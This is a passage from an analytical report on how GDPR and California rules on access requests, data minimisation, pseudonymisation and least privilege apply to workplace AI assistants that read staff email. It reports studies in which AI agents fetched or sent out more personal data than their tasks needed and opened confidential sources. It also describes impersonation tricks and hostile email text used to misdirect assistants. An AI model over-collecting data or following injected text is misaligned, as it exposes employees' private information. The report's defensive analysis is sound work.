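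In November 2026 Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined the likely effects in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. Turki reports that they applied the proposed rules to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information on how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems. The study concludes that drivers would find it harder to win such disclosure under the proposed rules, because a platform could reply that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. They might have to narrow their requests, challenge a refusal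 or pay for a lawyer before seeing anything.

The conclusion about the drivers is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' prediction of how courts would apply a text that is not yet final. The choice of cases also limits the study, because cases that workers won can show what workers stand to lose but not how many abusive requests the change would stop.

Employers say they receive many access requests. The German employers' federation BDA complains in *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026) of "strategic" requests from employees that cover years of accumulated data and overwhelm smaller companies. The complaint has some merit, because answering a request can mean searching colleagues' mail. It is weaker from a firm that has bought software to search all its mail in seconds, although someone still has to check and redact the results.

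In *Brillen Rottler*, decided on 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice held that a controller may refuse even a first request for personal data if it proves abusive intent, according to HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive*. An Austrian man had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data two weeks later. The optician refused, arguing that he was known for doing this to obtain damages. Controllers are likely to find abusive intent hard to prove, according to datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive*. If they refuse wrongly, that breach of the access right can itself give rise to a compensation claim, as described in E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages*.

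The proposal's reference to purposes "other than data protection" would go much further than this. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted his records so he could sue his dentist was entitled to a free copy without giving a reason. An engineer who suspects that she lost the hospital project because of her son's appointments is in the same position, since she wants evidence for a grievance. She also wants to check whether the firm used health data unlawfully, which is clearly a data protection purpose. Under the proposed wording, her employer would first decide which of these purposes counted.

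The EU's data protection regulators would allow an access request to be refused only if it was made with abusive intent, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion. That would stay close to *Brillen Rottler*, and the engineer's request would still be valid. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wants the limit dropped because workers rely on access requests to gather evidence. Its report *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which draws on experts in ten EU countries, found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced. Where regulators seldom act, an employee's access request may be the only check on what an AI assistant has passed to her manager.

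## Data minimisation: how much the system may take in and keep

Access requests are hard to answer when an assistant has copied every mailbox. Data minimisation addresses the cause by restricting what a controller may hold. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Storage limitation restricts how long the controller may keep the data.

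Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* that the word "adequate" can require more data rather than less. For example, a skills register that lists only certificates would omit an engineer who spent three years on hospital systems without sitting an exam, and an assistant that relied on it would keep overlooking her.

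California's "reasonably necessary and proportionate" test covers the collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information. It is based on the minimum information needed, the possible harm and any safeguards. The CPPA illustrates the minimum with an online shop, which may need a customer's order, payment and shipping details and an email address to complete a sale and confirm it. It gives automatic deletion within a set period as an example of a safeguard. The test still applies when a person has consented to the purpose, so an employee's consent to having her email scored does not by itself allow the firm to read everything she has ever sent.

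### Four points at which to set a limit

The firm can limit data at collection, retrieval, output and retention. Collection is what the connectors copy or index. Retrieval selects the passages sent to the language model with a manager's question. Output is what the manager sees or what an agent passes to another program. Retention is what remains afterwards.

A strict limit at one stage does not make up for a loose one at another. The assistant might show a manager only a name and a one-line reason while its index holds 600 mailboxes. Or it might index very little but keep every answer for ten years.

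### Searching 20,000 messages for five

One objection to limits on collection and retrieval is that nobody can tell whether a message is relevant until a person or a program has read it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the reasons minimisation is harder for agents than for conventional software. A request in ordinary language does not specify which data the agent will need, and someone has to set the agent's permissions before anyone knows.

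Suppose the engineer's mailbox holds 20,000 messages, and five of them show that she has worked with hospitals. Any search involves checking more messages than turn out to be relevant, so the legal standard cannot be whether each message proved necessary in hindsight. It is more useful to ask how many messages the software had to open to find the five, which depends on how the firm builds it.

The software can start by filtering on date, sender or folder. In an invented but realistic example, project folders and mail from health-sector clients over the past three years come to 1,200 messages. The software can then search their metadata (senders, recipients, dates and subject lines) and open only the 60 that look promising. It can fetch those 60 through the mail server's existing search function when a manager asks, and discard them afterwards.

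| Design | Messages whose content the assistant reads | Messages copied into a new index |
|---|---|---|
| Index everything | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Index project and client folders | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Filter, check metadata, fetch on demand | 60 | 0 |

Each step has a drawback. If one of the five messages sits in an old folder called "misc", the filter misses it. Ordinary mail search matches words rather than meanings, so a search for "hospital" may miss "the clinic rollout". Subject lines are personal data too, and one such as "Thursday physio" reveals as much as the message does. Fetching on demand is also slower, and the system rereads the same messages for the next question.

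The trial on past projects that tests necessity can also measure these losses, if someone finds the relevant messages by hand and counts how many each design retrieves. If the folder filter finds four of the five relevant messages and managers would have chosen the same engineer, the firm has little justification for indexing the other 18,800 messages. If the filter finds only one, the vendor has a case for a wider search.

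The objection holds for a request such as "find any talent we have overlooked". No folder or date range narrows that search, so the assistant would have to read everything. But that is a reason to doubt the purpose. A firm cannot make full access necessary by choosing a task that requires it, because it must still pass the legitimate-interests balancing test.

### Measuring what a task needs

Before language models became common, the main attempt to quantify "necessary" came from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Biega and colleagues tied the purpose to performance, counting data as necessary if removing them makes the recommendations noticeably worse, and defined two forms of minimisation. Global minimisation finds the smallest number of ratings per user, k, at which the average loss of quality across all users stays below a threshold λ. Per-user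 minimisation finds the smallest k at which every user's loss stays below λ.

Researchers tested data minimisation on about 2,500 people who had rated films from half a star to five stars. For 30% of these people, they hid most of the ratings and predicted the rest. With matrix factorisation, a standard method, the typical prediction error was 0.818 stars using all the available ratings and 0.843 using seven chosen at random, even though the latter withheld 90% of the data on average. The algorithm still had complete data on the other 70% of users, so minimising some people's data relied on keeping everyone else's.

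The average also hid large losses for some users. With a method that compares each user with similar users, the effect varied most among people who had rated few films. The same could happen in staffing, where a filter that works well on average may work badly for an engineer who does her best work by phone and writes little email. The firm therefore needs the per-user test as well as the global one.

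Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, applied the idea to text that people send to language models. Let x be the message and F the model. For each personal detail in x, software takes one of three actions: keep it, generalise it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it and leave a placeholder. The list of actions is a, and τ(x; a) is the message after those changes. R puts the original details back into the model's answer. Minimisation then means solving:

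maximise Priv(τ(x; a)) over all choices of a, subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Priv measures privacy, Util measures how useful the restored answer is, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The aim is to hide as much as possible while keeping the answer useful enough. The GDPR similarly lets the controller pursue a lawful purpose, then restricts the data to what that purpose needs.

The researchers used 533 prompts containing personal details: 315 real conversations with chatbots and 218 medical or legal multiple-choice questions. For each prompt, a program started with the most heavily censored version and restored details step by step until the model's answer passed. In the open conversations, an answer passed if another model, GPT-4o, judged it as good as the original. In the multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

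In the open conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only a generalised version of another 8.6%. The remaining 5.7% had to stay intact. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the nine models, needed 69.7% intact. Stronger models needed fewer details intact, which weakens the argument that a better assistant must see more. Two other models tried to guess the removed details from the remaining text and got between 2.7% and 7.7% right, depending on the dataset.

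The models were much worse at finding this minimum themselves. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose the actions directly, they mostly revealed more than the search had shown to be necessary, and tended to generalise details they could have removed. A firm therefore cannot just ask the assistant which data it needs.

It also cannot use the search to filter live mail, because the method compares the model's answer to the censored message with its answer to the original, so the model must see the original first. The search is a way of measuring on test data. The tasks also differ, since a person asking a chatbot to improve a letter rarely needs the model to know her name, whereas staffing advice is about particular people. Codes can replace their names, but their skills and availability have to stay.

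### Agents that fetch more than they need

An agent chooses what to read as it works, so a fixed filter on the prompt comes too late. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, tested this choice in 1,182 invented tasks. For each task, they defined a minimum scope in advance, which included an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory values and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a national identity number and home address.

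All ten agents fetched data beyond the scope, in 7% to 52% of tasks. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to over-collect more, though GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected less than half as often. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to avoid unnecessary data reduced its rate from 48% to 36%. Current models may behave better than these older ones, but the correlation gives no reason to expect that capability alone will fix the problem.

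In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave agents three ways to learn the same fact: ask the user, look it up in a public source or open a confidential account. Five models with freely downloadable weights opened the confidential account in 30% of successful runs, and in 45% when the user was unavailable. A general instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point. Labels that marked each source as more or less intrusive lowered it by seven points, and the instruction and labels together lowered it by fifteen. The labels take little effort to add and are worth adding, but an agent can still ignore them.

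Giving the agent a tool that cannot return more data than the task needs is more reliable. An agent checking who is free in March can call a calendar tool that returns only "busy" or "free" and cannot return appointment titles. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people who own a workflow set its scope with a privacy reviewer or similar expert, rather than leaving it to the agent.

If an agent works by reading the screen, a program on the employee's computer can censor each page before it leaves the machine. In *Minim*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each element of a page for sensitivity and for necessity to the task. It removes unnecessary elements, replaces necessary but sensitive ones with placeholders and keeps the rest. On 662 test cases drawn from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, it kept 12% of all elements and 95% of those critical to the task. It exposed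 about a tenth as much sensitive content irrelevant to the task as sending the full page would have. However, the researchers had planted much of that content, such as login codes and password prompts, and a sentence about a child's physiotherapy in the middle of a work email would be harder to catch.

Minimisation also applies to what an agent sends out. If a user asks about the weather near their cancer hospital, an agent may send the hospital's name to the weather service, which needs only the city. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024 and found unnecessary sensitive details in 81% to 88% of the models' calls to other programs. Their software rewrites each call before it goes out. It cut the details sent, weighted by sensitivity, by 81% to 92%, and the calls still worked. But it has to recognise the sensitive details first, and its basic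 version caught fewer than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers.

### Replacing names with codes

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. The firm could replace "Aoife Byrne" with "Engineer 17" before a prompt goes to the vendor, keep the list of codes in Dublin and restore the name in the answer.

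Whether "Engineer 17" is still personal data depends on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them, under codes, to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the authors that it would. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the press release on the ruling, sets out three findings:

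- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it.
- Coded data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding effectively prevents a recipient from identifying the people, the data may not be personal data for that recipient.
- The duty to inform people applies from the controller's point of view at the time of collection. The SRB should have told the authors about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

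The Court interpreted Regulation 2018/1725, but the definitions match the GDPR's. It sent the case back to the General Court, the EU's lower court.

The firm holds the list of codes, so "Engineer 17" remains personal data for the firm and all its duties continue, including the duty to name the vendor in its notice to staff. The GDPR might not apply to the vendor's handling of the coded text, but only if the vendor cannot reasonably work out who Engineer 17 is. That is unlikely with email, because people sign their messages, mention their children and describe each other as "the one who leaves early on Thursdays". A vendor that also runs the connectors has already seen the originals. Coding is still a useful safeguard, because a leaked prompt does less harm without names, but the firm should not rely on it to avoid its legal duties.

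The Commission put its own reading of the judgment into the Digital Omnibus, but the Council rejected that reading in February 2026 (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). The EDPB then adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July and consulted on them until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). One of the draft's criteria is that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data (William Fry, *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*). If data fail a criterion, the controller must further analyse whether the failure allows identification in practice.

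### Team averages and the sixth person

Some questions do not require data about individuals. A manager who wants to know whether a team is overloaded could see the average time its members work outside normal hours, estimated from when they send email. Tools that produce such figures often do not report on groups below a minimum size, such as five people.

A minimum group size can fail to hide one person's hours. Suppose a team of six averages 7 hours of after-hours work a week, and the manager then asks for the average of five of them and gets 6. Both groups are large enough, so the software reports both averages. The six worked 6 × 7 = 42 hours in total and the five worked 5 × 6 = 30, so the sixth person worked 12, which is plainly a specific and meaningful inference about her. This can happen without any snooping, for instance if she leaves the team and the dashboard recalculates last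 month's average for the remaining five.

The software could refuse any query whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. This stops a user from isolating one person's figure by simple subtraction, but the user can still do so by combining several larger queries. People with outside knowledge can also get around the rule. In a team of six, five colleagues who add up their own hours can work out the sixth person's hours from the team average.

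Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with all of these by adding random noise to each answer. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible answers:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can therefore change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. The guarantee holds whatever else the manager knows. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

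For an average, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. If the software caps each person's hours at 20 a week and the group size n is public, one person can shift the average by at most 20/n. The noise then has a scale of 20/(n × ε), which is also the average size of the error. For a team of six with ε = 1, that is 3.3 hours, so a true average of 7 could easily come out as 4 or 10. A manager who tried the subtraction would get 12 plus or minus about 40 hours (one standard deviation), which reveals almost nothing about a figure already known to be no more than 20.

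The noise that protects the sixth person also makes the team's average nearly useless. In an average for all 400 Dublin staff, the error would be only three minutes. But each release weakens the protection, because under the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. Keeping the year's total to ε = 1 would raise the Dublin error to 2.6 hours with 52 weekly releases, or 12 minutes with four quarterly ones. Differential privacy therefore suits occasional figures for large groups, but it cannot help with staffing advice, which has to distinguish one engineer from another.

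For a team of six, the more sensible choice is to drop the figure and have the manager ask people about their workload.

### How long to keep transcripts, indexes and memories

Storage limitation applies to every copy, and the copies serve different purposes. If the firm transcribes meetings to produce minutes, it no longer needs the transcript once the participants have approved the minutes. The firm should delete an index entry no later than the message it refers to, and probably sooner, because an email from 2019 is poor evidence of what an engineer can do now, even if the firm has to keep the email for its accounts.

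Italy's Garante issued guidance in June 2024 on email metadata, the logs that mail systems automatically generate about senders, recipients, times and sizes. Employers should normally keep the logs needed to run the system for no more than 21 days. They may keep them longer if they can demonstrate a particular need, but general collection over a longer period requires an agreement or authorisation under Article 4 of the Workers' Statute. The guidance does not cover the messages in an employee's own mailbox. A lasting index of who wrote to whom, built for managers, looks more like the logs than the mailbox, so in a Milan office the firm should query metadata afresh for each question and not store it.

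California law can require the firm to keep data that it would otherwise delete. Since October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, which implements its employment discrimination law, have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, including both the systems' inputs and their results. The regulations apply even if a system only assists a human decision, as long as the decision concerns an employment benefit. If project assignments count as employment benefits, the firm has to keep the recommendation about the Sacramento engineer and the passages it was based on. This requirement doesn't justify keeping the rest of the index or letting managers browse the stored records.

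Agent memory, the notes that some assistants keep for later conversations, is harder to control than an index. A note such as "Leaves early on Thursdays" can remain there long after the firm has deleted the email it came from. Users can usually delete such notes one by one or turn memory off. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, looked for options between these two. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted them into 15 categories. Some categories, such as accounts of emotionally vulnerable experiences, went beyond the usual legal lists.

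The researchers then built a gate called FENCE. The user selects categories once, and FENCE keeps conversations in those categories out of the assistant's memory while still letting the assistant use them for the current task. In a trial, 15 participants found this more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards.

Storage limitation requires that separation between using information now and keeping it. At work, though, the manager would control the assistant's memory even when it holds information about other people. The manager has no particular reason to tick the box for health when the physiotherapy appointments belong to the engineer's family. The firm would have to set the categories centrally and apply them to information about anyone. For the staffing assistant, it could simply turn memory off, because the skills register already holds the information needed for the next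 project.

### What developers and consultants think minimisation means

Someone has to turn these requirements into system settings. For *Privacy in ERP Systems*, Pang, Labunets and Gadyatskaya (2026) interviewed seven developers and nine consultants and managers at the Dutch office of an international consultancy. The interviewees worked on enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which companies use to run their accounts, stock and personnel records.

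Most of the developers and more than half of the consultants and managers could define data minimisation, but several interviewees said it played little part in their work. Many treated privacy as a matter of security and considered the job done if outsiders could not get in and roles restricted who saw what. One developer did minimise data, but to save on storage costs. Others assumed that the vendor had handled it. "The ERP system is already compliant," one manager said, "So you don't have to be mindful of the GDPR part." The consultants regarded what went into the system as the customer's responsibility, and customers sent real payroll files when the consultants had asked for test data.

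Interviews with sixteen volunteers from one company cannot establish how common these views are, and people who agree to an interview about privacy probably care about it more than most. But the gap they describe is easy to imagine when a firm buys an AI assistant. The vendor supplies a switch for each folder, the consultant waits for instructions, and the firm believes it has bought a compliant product, so every folder stays connected. To avoid this, the firm can specify in the order which folders and calendar fields the system may read, how many years of mail it may take in, and how many days it may keep the data. The firm can then refuse to accept the system until someone has shown that a message outside those limits does not appear in an answer.

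## Least-privilege access: what the system may open, and for whom

Limits on folders and years of mail determine how much data the assistant takes in. The firm must also decide what the assistant may open for each user, because a project manager and a payroll clerk should not get answers from the same files. Least privilege is the security principle that a user or program gets only the access its current task requires. Organisations rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

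### How least privilege differs from minimisation and purpose limitation

Data minimisation limits the data an organisation processes, and purpose limitation restricts what it uses the data for. Least privilege limits what a person or program can open, whether or not they ever open it.

Suppose a manager in Dublin once covered for a colleague in personnel and can still open the salary folder. An assistant that works with his permissions can open it too, although staffing the hospital project doesn't require salary data. This access breaks least privilege because it is unnecessary, even if the firm has good reason to hold the data and the assistant never opens the folder.

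By contrast, the manager's question about which engineers are slowest to answer email can satisfy least privilege and still violate purpose limitation. The firm could give the assistant a permission that covers only his own team, returns only the times of messages and expires after an hour. The question needs that much access, but grading staff is not one of the firm's purposes. Ordinary file permissions cannot detect this violation because they record who may open a file but not why.

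Two articles of the GDPR require something close to least privilege, though the regulation does not use the term. Article 25(2) requires default settings that limit access to what each purpose requires and do not open personal data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A firm could argue that a folder open to 600 staff is open to a definite number, but it would still have to show that all 600 need it. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised access, and binds the vendor directly as well as the firm. In California, section 1798.100(e) of the Civil Code requires reasonable security suited to the nature of the information.

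### Inherited permissions

In the usual design, as in Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant uses only the permissions of the employee who is asking. The firm does not need to set up new permissions, and the assistant should never reveal anything the employee could not already read.

Employees can usually read far more than anyone intended. People change teams and keep their old access. Someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, and a link made for one contractor never expires. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls permissions at the time of Copilot's launch in 2023 "an unmanaged jungle", in which much of the security came from files being hard to find.

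Suppose the Dublin manager has permission to open 200,000 files. He opened 900 of them last year, and he needs 12 to staff the hospital project. Until now, he has left the rest unopened mainly because he had no reason to look for them. The assistant can search all 200,000 every time he asks a question. If someone once saved a draft redundancy plan in a shared folder, the assistant could bring it up when he asks who will be free in March, even though he wasn't looking for it.

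Microsoft has used a similar example, in which a question about the organisation's structure brings up a confidential reorganisation, and it calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury says he has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells protection against this, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his explanation is sound. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, another vendor, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of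 exposing confidential data.

Removing old permissions helps a great deal. If the firm withdrew the manager's access to every file he had not opened in a year, his assistant could open over 99% fewer files. But he would also lose access to the contract he consults every three years, and 888 of the remaining 900 files would still be unrelated to the hospital project.

### Filtering search results by permission

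An assistant that searches its own index cannot count on the mail server to refuse a request, because it is reading a copy. The search has to apply the permissions itself. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), Arceo and Narsing of the software company Red Hat set out the condition for returning a passage d to a user u who has asked a question q:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Ordinary search tests only relevance, so if the redundancy plan is the best match for the manager's question, the search may return it whether or not the manager is allowed to read it.

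Their design is for "tenants", meaning departments or customers that share one system, and it works in four steps:

1. When the system takes in a document, it tags every passage with the tenant that owns it.
2. When someone asks a question, the server identifies them and checks whether they may search that collection at all.
3. The search compares the tags with the user's attributes and drops every passage the user may not see.
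4. The language model receives only what is left. The design assumes that the model might repeat anything it is given, so it never relies on instructing the model to keep a secret.

Arceo and Narsing tested this with three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They asked 300 questions aimed at another department's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it, none did. Another 90 questions used tricks such as impersonating someone with a different role. These retrieved forbidden passages in 62% to 80% of attempts without the filter and in none with it. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, a negligible delay next to the several seconds the model took to answer.

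The filter worked even when a program on the user's own computer ran the assistant, but a tampered program could call an unfiltered search instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the whole process on the server, which added about three seconds per answer in their tests.

The perfect score shows that the software applied its permissions correctly, but not that an employer's permissions are right, because each test document had one owner and a correct tag. The same filter would give the manager the redundancy plan, since the firm's records list him as allowed to open it. Email is also harder to tag than departmental documents, because one message can belong to a sender and nine recipients in different teams.

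Filtering by permission only after a search can hide passages the user is allowed to see. In one test, the system searched everything, took five times as many passages as it needed, and then removed the forbidden ones. With 100 passages in the collection, it found everything it should have. With 1,000 it found a tenth, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%, because other departments' passages had filled the shortlist. Nothing leaked, but a manager entitled to see the hospital project plan would have been told it did not exist. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

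*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that filtering after the search is not enough on its own, but for a different reason. By then the database has already released the forbidden passages, and one failed check would pass them to the model. The paper suggests filtering during the search, adding a second filter afterwards, and keeping the most restricted material in a separate store. The Dublin firm could follow that plan for its project files.

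If every stored passage is tagged with the people who may read it, one change of permission can mean updating every passage. In a project folder of 1,200 messages, each split into five passages, removing one engineer means rewriting 6,000 tags. The firm can avoid most of this work by tagging passages with the name of a group and looking up the group's members when a question arrives. The engineer then loses access as soon as she leaves the group.

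*ARBITER* (2025) tested whether a language model could decide what each role should see, using invented roles and a set of documents. The model reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as not ready for deployment. A 15% error rate would be far too high for a mailbox.

### Roles, attributes and access for one task

Most firms grant access by role. If everyone with the role "project manager" can open project folders, access is simple to run, but the manager of the hospital project can open every other project's folders too. A rule based on attributes can be narrower. It might let a user open a document only if she manages that project, the project is still active and the document is not a personnel record. *AGL-1* (2026) lists other attributes that a search could check, including geography, customer relationship, time limits and business purpose. But someone has to keep all these attributes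 correct. If nobody marks a project as finished, its manager keeps access to its documents.

Neither method narrows access to anything near the 12 files, because both base it on who the manager is rather than on what he is doing today. Granting access for a single task comes closer. When he asks about the hospital project, a separate program could read the request, give the assistant access to that project's folder, the skills register and the relevant free or busy times, and withdraw that access when the answer is ready. Nobody could have done this for human employees, because they do not write down each task before starting it, but an assistant receives its tasks as text.

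Noyan's *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) measures how much access is removed when an agent's permissions are limited by role and by task. Noyan used 600 invented office tasks from six departments, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible fifteen, and trained a small language model on 500 of them to predict those permissions. Limits by role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access held by an agent with all fifteen permissions. Adding limits based on the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

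But in 21% of the 100 test tasks, the model withheld a permission that the task needed, so the task would have failed or stopped to ask for help. Noyan had decided beforehand that anything above 10% was too much for real use. The headline figure also slightly overstates the system's performance, because it counts wrongly withheld permissions as access removed. The permissions were broad, too. "Read email" was one of the three that the model most often granted without need, and it can't limit access to 12 messages out of thousands. A mail assistant would need access limited for each task by folder, person and date as well as by tool.

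Asking the user to approve each extra permission is not much of a safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of such requests from its coding agent. They propose giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it obtain more on short leases, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each lease uses up part of a budget, and the price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of powers. If φ is the share of that combination the agent has already held in the session, the price is multiplied by

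s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The scheme forbids one combination of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and sending messages or changing things. An agent that has held one of these pays 1.5 times the base price, and one that has held two pays 3 times. The system refuses the third outright. This matters for mail because hostile text in a message can misdirect an assistant with broad access. An agent that had read a customer's email and a sick note would be unable to send anything until it started a new session, which would frustrate an employee who only wanted it to reply to the customer. Nobody has yet shown how well the scheme works in practice.

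### Whose identity the agent uses

An assistant that inherits its user's permissions can open more files than it should. It still cannot carry out the firm's original plan, because a manager does not have access to his engineers' mailboxes. The vendor would solve this by giving the assistant its own account, which could read all 600 mailboxes.

If the assistant has a separate account, the logs show which files it opened and which the manager opened. If it works under his name, they show him reading 300 files in a minute. A separate account also lets the firm suspend the assistant without locking the manager out. The risk is that he can ask the assistant for material he could not open himself. Arceo and Narsing list this among the weaknesses of ordinary agents, which call tools with the agent's credentials instead of the user's.

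A sensible rule is to let the assistant use only what both its own account and the person asking are allowed to open. The narrower staffing assistant works under that rule if managers can already see the sources it uses. The whole-mailbox assistant would have almost nothing to search unless the firm let managers bypass the permissions on their colleagues' mail.

Software can sometimes legitimately open records that its user may not see. Payroll software, for example, tells an employee her tax without showing her everyone else's. But it returns one defined figure, while an AI assistant writes free text and can disclose too much of what it has read, even when its access is valid.

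### Copies that escape the original permissions

Suppose the manager moves to another project and the firm removes his access to the hospital folder that afternoon. The assistant may have made several copies by then.

| Copy | How it escapes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Old permissions remain until the next update, perhaps overnight | Check current permissions for each question |
| Cached answer | The assistant reuses one manager's answer for another who asks the same thing | Reuse answers only for people with the same access |
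| Open conversation | Passages he retrieved in the morning are still in the chat | Check again at each turn, or end the session |
| Saved summary | It takes on the permissions of the folder where he saves it | Carry over the limits of its sources |
| Shared memory | A note from a restricted file helps to answer the whole team | Keep separate memories for each user or project |

Parkinson and colleagues handle open conversations in a crude but safe way. Until the system discards a session's contents, they treat the session as if it still had every kind of access it has ever had.

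Summaries are the hardest to control. If a summary draws on 12 files, then under the strict rule only people who may open all 12 could see it, and that may be only the manager who asked for it. Firms will be tempted to relax the rule for convenience. One compromise is to save links to restricted files instead of their contents, so that each reader's permissions apply when they click.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

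A rule can fail even when an employer has set it correctly. Microsoft lets firms label an email "confidential" and set a policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test that shows how the policy should work. The tester sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

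For at least several weeks, Copilot Chat ignored the labels on messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders and summarised the messages. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and on 3 February Microsoft issued a customer notice, CW1226324, blaming "a code issue". Microsoft began to deploy a patch within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, but the patch took more than two weeks to spread. It had reached most affected systems by 20 February, TechInformed reported, and Microsoft later said that it had updated enterprise customers worldwide. The public notices did not include the date the defect began or the number of organisations affected.

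Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is fair, since Copilot was summarising people's own messages back to them. It is less reassuring for customers who had used the label to keep certain text away from an AI system, no matter who was asking.

If the Dublin firm gave managers an assistant that searches everyone's mail, it would have no such defence, and the same error would let a manager read a summary of an engineer's confidential message to the personnel department. Labels work only if the vendor's code does, and any update could break it, so the firm should keep personnel correspondence out of the assistant's reach and use labels as a second safeguard.

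## What AI agents disclose from the data they can read

Access rules determine what an agent may open, but not what it writes afterwards or who receives it. Suppose a tester in Dublin emails his team lead to say that he is off from 9 to 20 March for a back operation, and asks her to move a site visit with a hospital that is a customer. She may read that message, and so may an agent that works with her permissions. She asks the agent to arrange a new date with the hospital's IT manager, and it writes that the visit has to move because the tester is having back surgery. The agent has disclosed his operation to a customer, even though every permission worked as intended.

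### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, gives a way to describe this mistake. On her account, privacy is different from secrecy. People share information in settings that have their own norms, such as a clinic, a family or a workplace, and a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Five parameters describe each flow:

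| Parameter | The tester's email | The agent's email |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The tester | The tester |
| Sender | The tester | The team lead, through her agent |
| Recipient | The team lead | The hospital's IT manager |
| Type of information | Dates of absence and a medical reason | The same |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | In confidence, so that she can plan around his absence | To explain a change of date |

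Changing a single parameter can make the second flow proper. The agent could send the IT manager the new date without the reason, or send the reason to the personnel department, which records sick leave. If the tester had said he didn't mind the customer knowing, the terms would be different and the agent's email would be fine as it stands. A filter that removed every mention of an operation would wrongly withhold the reason from the personnel department.

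Norms can also be unclear. If the tester had worked beside the hospital's staff for years, telling them might be ordinary courtesy. Anyone testing an agent therefore has to decide first which flows of information are proper.

### How often agents disclosed too much in CI-Work

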